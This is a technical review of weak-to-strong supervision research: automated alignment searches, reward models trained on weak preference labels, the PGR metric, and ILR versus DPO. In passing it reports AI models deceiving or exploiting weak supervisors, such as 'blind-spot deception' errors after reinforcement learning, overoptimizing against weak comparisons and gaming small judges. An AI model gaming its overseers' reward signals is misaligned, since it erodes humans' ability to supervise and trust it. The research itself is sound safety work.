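Anthropic's next report on automated research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), adopted much of that advice but did not return to weak-to-strong training. Instead, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behavior, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The researchers also ran a final test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns. Petri played no part in choosing the methods for these ten searches.

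For all ten behaviors, the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. A search can therefore find methods that carry over to new tests, but its breadth seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues let a team optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The April search, which used a single chat task, was closer to this narrow design, but its best method transferred much better.

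Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods that ranked higher on the agents' leaderboard did better in the Petri test, which scores behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, too, most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The pattern is tentative because the researchers tested only four methods for each of these two behaviors, but it is what one would expect if differences among the top entries were largely noise or overfitting.

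The August study also included a more successful trial on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the search closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in 60 hours, while the released model closed 72%. Petri both guided the search and measured the result, so selection may have inflated this figure too. The main difference from the trial on Sonnet 4 is that the agent searched directly on the large model instead of reusing a method found on small ones.

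A search guided by PGR needs correct labels, so it could not be run on questions that people cannot answer. Researchers would have to find a method on questions with known answers and then trust it on the others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people still have to judge whether results from this kind of research will hold outside the experiment, and that such judgments are hard to check. The April study's uneven transfer results are more informative for making that judgment than its score of 0.97.

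## Reward models trained on weak preference labels

The agents in the April 2026 search worked on pairs of chat replies, the kind of data used to train reward models. Reward modeling was the hardest of the three task families in the 2023 experiment, and naive finetuning recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on it. Later researchers repeated the task with public data and open models, and a few then trained assistants on weak preference labels.

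### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model gives each reply a score, but its training data contain only comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater prefers A. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reply the rater chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so it is higher when the model's prediction is wrong.

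With a weak supervisor, a soft label q takes the place of the rater's choice. If p is the student's own probability that A beats B, the loss becomes:

loss = −q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so if the supervisor gives reply A a 60% chance of being preferred and the student's score difference is 1, training pulls that difference down to about 0.4. Naive finetuning therefore trains the student to match the supervisor's confidence as well as its choice of reply.

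A reward model's errors can do more damage than a sentiment classifier's because the reward model replaces the human rater in RLHF. Reinforcement learning favors replies that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so one mistake can affect much of what the assistant learns afterward. A reward model that judges 90% of ordinary pairs correctly may be much less accurate on the replies that reinforcement learning finds, but most studies report accuracy only on ordinary pairs.

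### Finetuning on the replies first

Burns and colleagues partly remedied the poor 2023 result with generative finetuning. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, as in pretraining. They kept the replies that raters had ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal which replies people had preferred. The idea is that a model learns a concept more easily from poor labels if the concept is already prominent in its internal representations. The extra step raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had also gone through it.

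As on the language tasks, students overfitted to the weak labels when the gap between the models was large, often well before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point according to the correct labels added about 5 points of PGR. Combined with generative finetuning, this brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, comparable with the language and chess tasks. But a real supervisor would have no correct labels for deciding when to stop, so only the gain from generative finetuning would be available in practice.

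Part of that gain may not come from better use of the weak labels. People or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the student may have learned from them what good answers look like. The supervisor also apparently did not get the extra finetuning, so PGR would rise even if the student and the ceiling improved equally. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.10. If generative finetuning adds two points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 3/12, or 0.25, although the weak labels contribute nothing more.

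Later work on ordinary reward models supports the general idea. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on a large amount of unlabelled data and then on preference labels. The model generalized better than several alternatives, though its preference labels did not come from a weak supervisor.

### Six datasets and tests on unseen sources

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether weakly supervised reward models still work on preference data from other sources. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

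| Dataset | Category | Pairs for training the student | Average length of preferred reply | Preferred reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | 57,698 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | 8,854 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | 26,874 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | 21,127 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 13,437 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmless | 3,931 | 47 | 34% |

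The datasets also differ in who judged the replies and how. Anthropic's raters chose the better of two replies, HelpSteer3 combines graded judgments from several people, and UltraFeedback uses ratings from GPT-4.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. The Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base models used in 2023. The researchers split each dataset between supervisor and student as in the 2023 experiment and repeated every run with three random seeds. They tested each student on data from its training source and, without further training, on the other two datasets in its category. This gave 12 results per method on the training source and 24 on unseen sources.

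Le and colleagues report three measures, all in percentage points of accuracy:

- **Raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the training source.
- **Out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on an unseen source.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any loss on the training source. The loss is the amount by which the student fell below its supervisor there, or zero if it did not.

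For example, the Qwen supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.74% on that source, and its naively trained student scored 72.68%, a raw gain of −3.06. On UltraFeedback, the student was 0.17 points ahead of the supervisor, so its net transfer score there is 0.17 − 3.06 = −2.89.

### Results for naive training, the confidence loss and SEAM

The researchers compared naive training with the confidence loss and two other methods. In SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons for a judgment, based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. The fourth method, representation anchoring, is their own. Averaging the accuracies over both model families gives these results:

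| Method | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score | Below supervisor on training source | Below supervisor on unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.20 | 2.43 | 2.10 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 24 |
| Confidence loss | 0.65 | 2.53 | 1.97 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 24 |
| SEAM | −6.52 | 0.76 | −6.70 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 24 |
| Representation anchoring | 2.32 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 24 |

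With naive training, all six Llama students beat their supervisors on the training source, but three of the six Qwen students did not. On UltraFeedback and RAIL, the Qwen students fell short by about half a point, which is within the variation between seeds. On HelpSteer3, the student fell 3.06 points below its supervisor, which is too large a gap for seed variation to explain. The ceiling there was 3.5 points above the supervisor, so the student had room to improve.

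Naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on unseen sources, tied one and lost one by 0.04 points. Le and colleagues describe transfer to these sources as fragile, but the students kept their lead better than the paper's title suggests. Their average lead was about twice as large as on the training source. One reason is that the supervisors also did much worse on unfamiliar data, so a student could beat its supervisor and still be nearly useless as a reward model. For example, the Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 74.0% to 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing, and its student reached only 54.4%.

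A student's raw gain on its own source was also a poor predictor of its gain on other datasets. The Qwen student trained on Anthropic Helpful gained 0.45 points on its own source but 5.57 on HelpSteer3. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.74 points on its own source but 0.60 on Anthropic Helpful.

The confidence loss produced more uneven results. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, it raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 points to 8.06 but put the student 2.12 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3. For the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless, it turned a gain of 2.05 points on PKU-SafeRLHF into a drop of 1.72. These results fit the earlier pattern, in which the confidence loss worked best when the student was far more accurate than its supervisor. Most students here were only a few points more accurate.

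SEAM often lost points on the training source but produced some of the largest gains on other datasets. Its labels may follow general principles more closely than they follow the habits of one dataset's raters. Its largest loss, 15.67 points, came with Llama and HelpSteer3, where it also gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful, for a net transfer score of −5.72. That score is a fair measure if the reward model has to work on both kinds of data, but a developer who needed it only for the new kind would care about the 9.95-point gain.

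### Representation anchoring and simpler controls

Le and colleagues suspected that finetuning on weak labels pushes the student toward features specific to one dataset, at the expense of more general ones from pretraining. Representation anchoring limits this drift. A frozen copy of the original strong model reads the same replies during training, and the loss includes a penalty for moving away from it:

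loss = weak-label loss + λ × average squared distance between the two models' activations

The distance covers only the tokens of the two replies, at the model's last layer. The researchers discard the frozen copy after training. In one representative run, the method added about 14% to training time.

All but one of the anchored students beat their supervisors on the training source, and the other tied. On average, the anchored students exceeded the strong ceiling by 0.11 points. On unseen sources, only the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its supervisor, by 2.61 points on Anthropic Helpful. Several anchoring results differ by up to 0.9 points between the paper's summary and its full list of accuracies, so small advantages for the method deserve some caution.

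The researchers also tried simpler ways of limiting how much the student changes. These are the results for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3:

| Method | How it limits change | Raw gain | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | No added limit | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation | Keeps 75% of the change in the weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
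| Early stopping | Uses validation data from the training source | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Lower-rank finetuning | Trains fewer added weights | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | Penalizes distance from the original weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Representation anchoring | Penalizes distance from the original activations | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method helped on both unseen sources, and on UltraFeedback L2-SP did better than anchoring. Anchoring had its clearest advantage on Anthropic Helpful. The researchers also chose anchoring's λ in that setting, which may favor it a little, but they kept the same value for all the other datasets and for Qwen. When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping and lower-rank finetuning left the student almost four points below its supervisor, while the anchored student scored 0.33 points above it.

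These results lend some support to EleutherAI's argument that a student should do better if it stays close to its starting point. EleutherAI's own attempts had failed, and Burns and colleagues saw no strong results from related methods in preliminary tests. The right amount of anchoring seems to be small. Le and colleagues got their best results with the smallest of the three values of λ they tried, so an even smaller one might work better.

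To see what anchoring had changed inside the model, they trained linear probes on the finished students' activations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probes reached 75.2% on the anchored student and 71.1% on the naive one. Without a figure for the original model, it is unclear whether anchoring preserved this information or helped the student acquire it.

### How much of the deficit comes from weak labels

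A student can do badly on an unseen source because its training labels were weak or because that source differs from the one it was trained on. To separate these causes, Le and colleagues trained two more reward models on correct labels, one from the student's training source and the other from the test source.

The naive Llama student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. The same strong model scored 61.0% there after training on correct HelpSteer3 labels, and 72.6% after training on Anthropic Helpful's own labels. Of the 18.2-point gap between the student and the model trained on Anthropic Helpful, 6.6 points come from the weak labels and 11.7 from training on a different dataset.

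Across all 24 tests, naive training had an average deficit of 6.37 points, and training on correct labels still left a deficit of 5.22. Anchoring reduced the 1.15 points due to weak labels to 0.23 but could not affect the rest. Most of the failure on unseen sources is therefore an ordinary problem with preference data. Some of it may be impossible to fix, because raters for different datasets can disagree about which reply is better. The Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, below the weak supervisor's 59.4%.

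This is only partly reassuring for people supervising a superhuman model. Weak labels did little extra damage here, but the supervisors performed only slightly below the ceiling. Even if a person labels familiar material correctly, the resulting reward model might still fail on unfamiliar cases.

### When PGR breaks down

The same study contains an extreme example of how a small gap between supervisor and ceiling distorts PGR. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. The anchored student scored 90.18%, a raw gain of 2.21 points, and because the gap was only 0.08 points, its PGR was about 2,700%. The anchored Llama student on HelpSteer3 had a larger raw gain of 3.57 points, but its PGR was only 67% because the gap was 5.31 points.

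Random variation can even change the sign of the PGR. The ceiling's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF had a standard deviation of 0.42 points across seeds. If its accuracy had been one standard deviation lower, the ceiling would have been 0.34 points below the supervisor, and the same student would have had a PGR of −650%.

One such case can raise an average enough to suggest that students usually exceeded the ceiling. The 12 PGRs for naive training have a mean of 141%, but the mean is 61% without the Qwen result on PKU-SafeRLHF. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 54% overall, 84% for Llama and −16% for Qwen.

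It is therefore better to report all three accuracies, the raw gain in points, and the variation between seeds. Adding PGR is useful only when the gap is several times larger than that variation. When summarizing many datasets, the total gain divided by the total gap is much more stable than the mean PGR.

The PGR of 54%, compared with 10% in 2023, comes from an average gap of only 2.2 points between supervisor and ceiling. The average naive gain was 1.2 points, which would be a PGR of 12% if the gap were 10 points. The new results therefore do not show that reward modeling has become easy for weak supervisors. They also do not test the very large differences in compute that the 2023 study included.

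### Optimizing an assistant against weak preferences

Burns and colleagues left open whether a weakly supervised reward model would still work once an assistant was trained to maximize its scores. Le and colleagues instead ran a milder test, in which the reward model picks the best of four replies. Anchored Llama models picked the right reply from UltraFeedback 45% to 55% of the time, depending on their training source, and did 2.2 points better on average than naive ones. Choosing among four existing replies leaves little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

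*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tested GPT-2 and OPT reward models on harmlessness, and most students beat their supervisors. It then gave the students a second, conflicting goal, which made them less accurate on harmlessness. At least about 20% of the new errors, and over half in some cases, were on examples that the strong model knew well and the supervisor did not, so the supervisor would have difficulty noticing them.

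Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They had a weak Llama model label preference pairs, trained a second reward model on those labels, and used reinforcement learning to train a strong Llama model against that reward model. For comparison, they finetuned other strong models directly on the replies the weak model preferred. For each strong model, they measured the share of its errors where it was confident and the weak model was unsure.

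| Dataset | How the weak model was trained | Strong model finetuned on preferred replies | Strong model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Supervised finetuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Supervised finetuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share in all four comparisons, but by very different amounts. Osooli and colleagues call these errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure does not show intent to deceive. The measure also partly depends on how much a model's confidence varies, because a model whose probabilities are all close to 0.5 cannot make confident errors. The test used existing pairs of replies, so it does not show whether the strong models had learned to write bad replies that the reward model overrated.

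Other studies optimized a model without human preference labels but had no weak supervisor in the 2023 sense. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a Claude assistant with an unsupervised reward model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same labelling method for moral judgments. Its reward model was 71% to 75% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels, and was then used to train an assistant.

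In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o judged a Qwen model's solutions to integration problems during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o solved only 42% of the problems itself, compared with Qwen's 50%, but Qwen still improved substantially. Checking an integral is easier than finding one, so this is a favorable case for a weaker judge. The model exploited small judges unless their prompts were carefully written.

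Accuracy on pairs also doesn't fully predict how well a reward model trains an assistant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared several reward models by using each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Early in training, one of them worked better than the true reward it was meant to approximate. The study's proposed explanation is reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the assistant's replies. If all the replies get nearly the same score, the assistant has little to learn from. Weak soft labels could make this worse, because labels close to 0.5 teach the student to give similar scores.

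*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly found that models that score individual reasoning steps were useful for choosing solutions and for reinforcement learning, even though they did not locate every mistake. A gain of one or two points in pairwise accuracy may therefore matter more or less than it seems.

DPO avoids a separate reward model by training the assistant directly on preferred and rejected replies. Jeon and colleagues used this approach with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, and used GPT-4o to compare replies. On harmlessness, the supervisor's win rate was 59.8%, the naive student's 61.5% and the ceiling's 67.0%, for a PGR of 0.23. PGR was nearly the same (0.22) when the supervisors had learned only from helpfulness data, but those students had three times as many training examples. Weighting three supervisors with their method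 raised PGR to 0.53 in the first setting and 0.59 in the second.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, gave each weak label a weight based on the supervisor's confidence:

weight = 2 × (probability of the preferred reply − 0.5)

A 60% preference gets a weight of 0.2, and a 95% preference gets 0.9. The supervisors had at most half a billion parameters and were trained on human labels for 30% of the data. Training them as Bradley–Terry reward models gave an average accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 54.9% for supervised finetuning followed by DPO. The supervisor's training method can therefore matter as much as how the student uses its labels.

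A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with DPO had an average score over three datasets of 73.7% with human labels, 74.8% with unweighted weak labels and 75.6% with weighted weak labels. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the final model's reply higher than the reply from the model before preference training. The starting models had learned from either human or weak labels, so the scores may reflect different baselines as well as different final quality. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

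## Weak supervision of text generation, by small models and by people

Developers usually finetune a model on written examples of good answers, called demonstrations, before preference training with a method such as DPO. On tasks that are too hard for people, people's demonstrations and comparisons of answers would both contain mistakes. The 2023 experiment did not test this, because its students predicted labels, preferences or chess moves instead of writing text.

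### What changes with whole answers

A yes-or-no label gives the student one piece of information, which is either right or wrong. With a written answer, the student trains on every word, so it can learn the supervisor's reasoning, length and tone along with its mistakes. A written answer can also be good in one respect and bad in another, as when it fluently explains the wrong concept. Written answers usually come without a probability, so the student has no measure of how confident the supervisor was in each one.

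Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one. But a supervisor that only compares is limited to the answers it is given, and if both are wrong, its choice provides little information about the right one.

### Weak demonstrations followed by weak comparisons

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both kinds of supervision together, using three open models: Google's Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

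| Task | Supervisor | Student | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Final answer must be correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Final answer must be correct |
| Database queries in SQL (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Query must return the correct result |
| Safe instruction following (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o compares the reply with a reference answer |

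The researchers split each training set in half, as in the 2023 experiment. They used correct answers for the first half to train two copies of the supervisor. The first copy learned to write answers, and the second learned to compare them by distinguishing correct answers from poor ones written by partly trained versions of the first copy. The first copy then wrote answers for the second half, and the researchers finetuned the student on them. In each of several rounds of DPO that followed, the student wrote new answers, the second copy picked one from each pair, and the researchers trained the student on those choices.

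Finetuned students outperformed their supervisors in all four settings, so the basic effect extends to written answers. But the students remained well below the same models finetuned on correct demonstrations. DPO, which was meant to narrow this gap, added little or nothing and sometimes lowered accuracy. When Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on mathematics, the student's accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four.

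To find the cause, Ye and colleagues replaced the weak comparisons with those of an oracle that checked both answers against the correct one and always picked the better. DPO then improved the student even after finetuning on weak demonstrations. The bad comparisons were therefore the main obstacle, although weak demonstrations also made DPO less effective.

### Overoptimization or too small an update

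DPO's β setting controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. A small β worked best with oracle comparisons, because the student had learned many of its supervisor's mistakes and needed to change a lot to correct them.

With weak comparisons, a small β led to overoptimization. The student became better at writing answers that the supervisor preferred, but its accuracy fell. A large β prevented this but kept the student close to its starting point, which was full of mistakes. Only a narrow range of settings gave any improvement, and finding that range in practice would require correct answers to test against.

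### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues proposed using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead of training the student on them directly. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), repeats these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Finetune one copy of the strong model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would tend to repeat mistakes it had memorized.
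4. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, but change at most 15% of the dataset per round. If the supervisor prefers more new answers than that, use those it is most confident about.
6. Finetune a fresh copy of the strong model on the whole revised dataset.

Because the final model starts fresh each time, it can differ greatly from the previous one without carrying over that model's mistakes. At worst, a wrong comparison adds one bad answer to the dataset.

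The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems for Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B. One DPO variant compares the student's answers with the original demonstrations, as ILR does. The other uses a loss designed for noisy preferences.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with the original demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
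| DPO with a noise-tolerant loss | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR's best result is a modest 2.6 points above DPO's best, but ILR kept improving for three rounds while DPO declined from the second round on. ILR also beat DPO in the other three settings, and its advantage on mathematics was larger with the 70-billion-parameter student.

The weak supervisor's comparisons were essential. Performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations with the student's answers without using these comparisons.

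How good the supervisor has to be depends on how many of the old answers are already right. Suppose the old and new answers differ on 100 problems, and exactly one of the two is right each time. If the supervisor picks the right answer 65% of the time and there is no limit on replacements, about 65 of the chosen answers will be right. That lowers accuracy if more than 65 of the old answers were right, and raises it if fewer were. The same supervisor therefore becomes less useful as the dataset improves, which may be why accuracy slipped in the fourth round.

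### Supervision by people in a hurry

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people. They recruited online workers to answer 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests to an assistant. Workers had one to two minutes to write each answer without looking anything up, and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. The researchers ran two rounds each of ILR and DPO on Llama 3 70B, collecting 1,000 comparisons per round for each method, and had GPT-4o judge the results.

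ILR improved the student quickly and in both rounds. With DPO, the student improved slowly under a strong penalty, and under a weaker penalty it improved quickly at first and then leveled off. In both rounds of ILR, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. For example, one person asked to explain "random forest" had described an unmapped forest, and a worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

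Most weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of a person, but the demonstrations in this one came from human workers. A small model makes mistakes because it has learned less from its training data, whereas these workers misread questions, lacked specialist knowledge or ran out of time. The experiment shows that a strong student can improve on demonstrations with human errors too.

The study is less informative about human comparisons. The results most resembled the simulations with weak demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still judge these answers well under time pressure. People supervising a superhuman model might not be able to judge its answers well. Workers also replaced fewer answers in the second round, possibly because the model's answers had become harder to evaluate.

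The scoring may also have favored ILR. AI judges tend to score longer answers higher, and the workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's. Replacing the workers' answers with model-written text could have raised the score partly by teaching the student to write more.

### Preference labels from a very small model

Other researchers have had more success with weak preference labels. Afzali and colleagues weighted each label by the supervisor's confidence. They used OPT-125M to supervise OPT-1.3B, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 7 billion. They trained the comparison models with ordinary DPO on human labels for all the pairs, including the 30% used to train the supervisors. Each score is again how often a reward model preferred the final model's reply to the earlier version's, so 50% means no improvement.

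| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted weak labels | Qwen 7B, all human labels | Qwen 7B, weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

Weighted weak labels gave the best results in seven of eight cases, although the supervisors agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time. The supervisors' confidence in their labels seems to explain much of this. In an experiment without weights, OPT-1.3B averaged 66.7% on the first three datasets with all the weak labels and 70.0% with only the most confident 30%.

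One possible explanation is that confident labels mark the pairs in which one reply is clearly better. Human labels might benefit from the same selection, but the researchers did not weight them in these comparisons. The results therefore do not show that a tiny model judges replies better than people do.

The human baseline also varies between experiments. For OPT-1.3B on the combined data, what appears to be the same baseline is 64.4% in one experiment and 71.5% in another, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

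### Contrasting a weak model with its earlier self

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to get better answers out of the weak model. It uses two versions of that model, one from before preference training and one from after. The difference between them shows what the training taught. When writing an answer, the method scores each possible next token as follows:

score = (1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

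For example, preference training might raise one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and leave another's at 0.4. The trained model alone would choose the second token. With α at 0.5, the first scores −0.05 and the second −0.46, so the method chooses the first. The method also ignores tokens less than a tenth as likely as the trained model's top choice, to avoid generating nonsense.

The student is first finetuned on answers written this way, then trained with DPO, with these answers as the preferred replies and its own as the rejected ones. The experiments used supervisors with 3 billion parameters and students with 7 or 8 billion, all already trained as assistants. The table gives average win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on two tests of instruction following.

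| Training | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Finetuning on answers from before the supervisor's preference training | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| The same with a confidence loss | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Finetuning on answers from after the supervisor's preference training | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| DPO on the supervisor's preferences | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Contrastive answers, finetuning only | 48.0% | 36.7% |
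| Contrastive answers, finetuning and DPO | 52.7% | 41.6% |

Ordinary finetuning on the untrained supervisor's answers made the students much worse, and the confidence loss reversed little of the decline. The contrastive method produced large gains. The ranking of methods stayed the same when GPT-5 or people judged the answers.

However, the supervisor was not very weak. It had been trained on preference labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than the supervisor and about the size of the students. After similar training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average win rate of 37.8%, above the untrained 7-billion-parameter student's 35.2%. The full method still made the student perform much better than its supervisor, but part of the useful signal came from the larger reward model.

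The method worked better when supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. This is less encouraging for supervising superhuman models, where the gap would be large.

### Why the results on DPO disagree

The size gap between supervisor and student does not explain why DPO failed for Ye and colleagues but worked elsewhere. Their students had 3.5 to 35 times as many parameters as their supervisors. In the experiments by Afzali and colleagues, OPT-1.3B had about 10 times as many as its supervisor, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student had 28 times as many. The gap may still affect how much a student gains. On the combined data, the advantage of weighted weak labels over human ones fell steadily as Qwen students grew, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 for the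 largest, but it did not fall steadily for OPT students.

Filtering does not explain the disagreement either, because Ye and colleagues filtered too, keeping only the 15% of comparisons about which the supervisor was most confident. In the mathematics experiment with the 7-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy after one round of DPO from 32% to 36%. Filtering by confidence helped in both studies but was not enough in theirs.

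How researchers measured success explains more. On mathematics and SQL, an answer is either correct or not. The more favorable studies measured whether a reward model or an AI judge preferred the new replies, and a model can improve on that measure without becoming more capable. With the contrastive method, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics went from 80.4% to 80.2% and Llama's from 75.3% to 75.7%, even as their win rates rose by more than 15 points. The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DPO also did poorly on SaferPaca, where GPT-4o judged the replies.

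The supervisors' training probably mattered too. Afzali and colleagues trained their supervisors on human choices between the same kinds of replies that the supervisors later labeled. In their DPO experiments, Ye and colleagues trained supervisors to recognize a small model's poor answers, then had them judge a larger model's answers, whose mistakes may have been harder to spot. The success of oracle comparisons fits this explanation, but no one has varied the supervisor's training while keeping everything else fixed.

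### Weak answers that damaged the student

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also outperforms the same strong model given no weak supervision. The student models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had already trained as assistants.

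In one task, small models such as Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual errors. The student model was supposed to learn the style but not the errors. With ordinary finetuning, it learned both, and the content of its answers became substantially worse than before training.

To fix this, the researchers put a few weak answers, typically five, into the untrained student's prompt and had it answer the other training questions in the same style. They then finetuned the student on these new answers. The next table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the student and Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. The results are GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 10, of answers to 100 questions about common misconceptions.

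| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The third method was a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers could not apply to OpenAI's closed models. It preserved the content but taught the model little of the style. Bootstrapping did the reverse, and only refinement did reasonably well on both.

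In another experiment, GPT-4o inserted errors into short biographies of famous women. Finetuning GPT-4o-mini on these biographies lowered its accuracy rating from 8.76 to 6.81 out of 10. When GPT-4o-mini corrected the biographies before training on them, its rating was 8.77. This tests the effect of damaged answers more than weak supervision, because a strong model introduced the errors on purpose.

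Refinement was less effective at improving ability. On mathematics problems, training on weak answers often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse, while training on refined answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers. Somerstep and colleagues concluded from this that better refinement methods may be necessary, but an extensively trained model may also have little ability left to elicit.

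### When a student can correct its own training data

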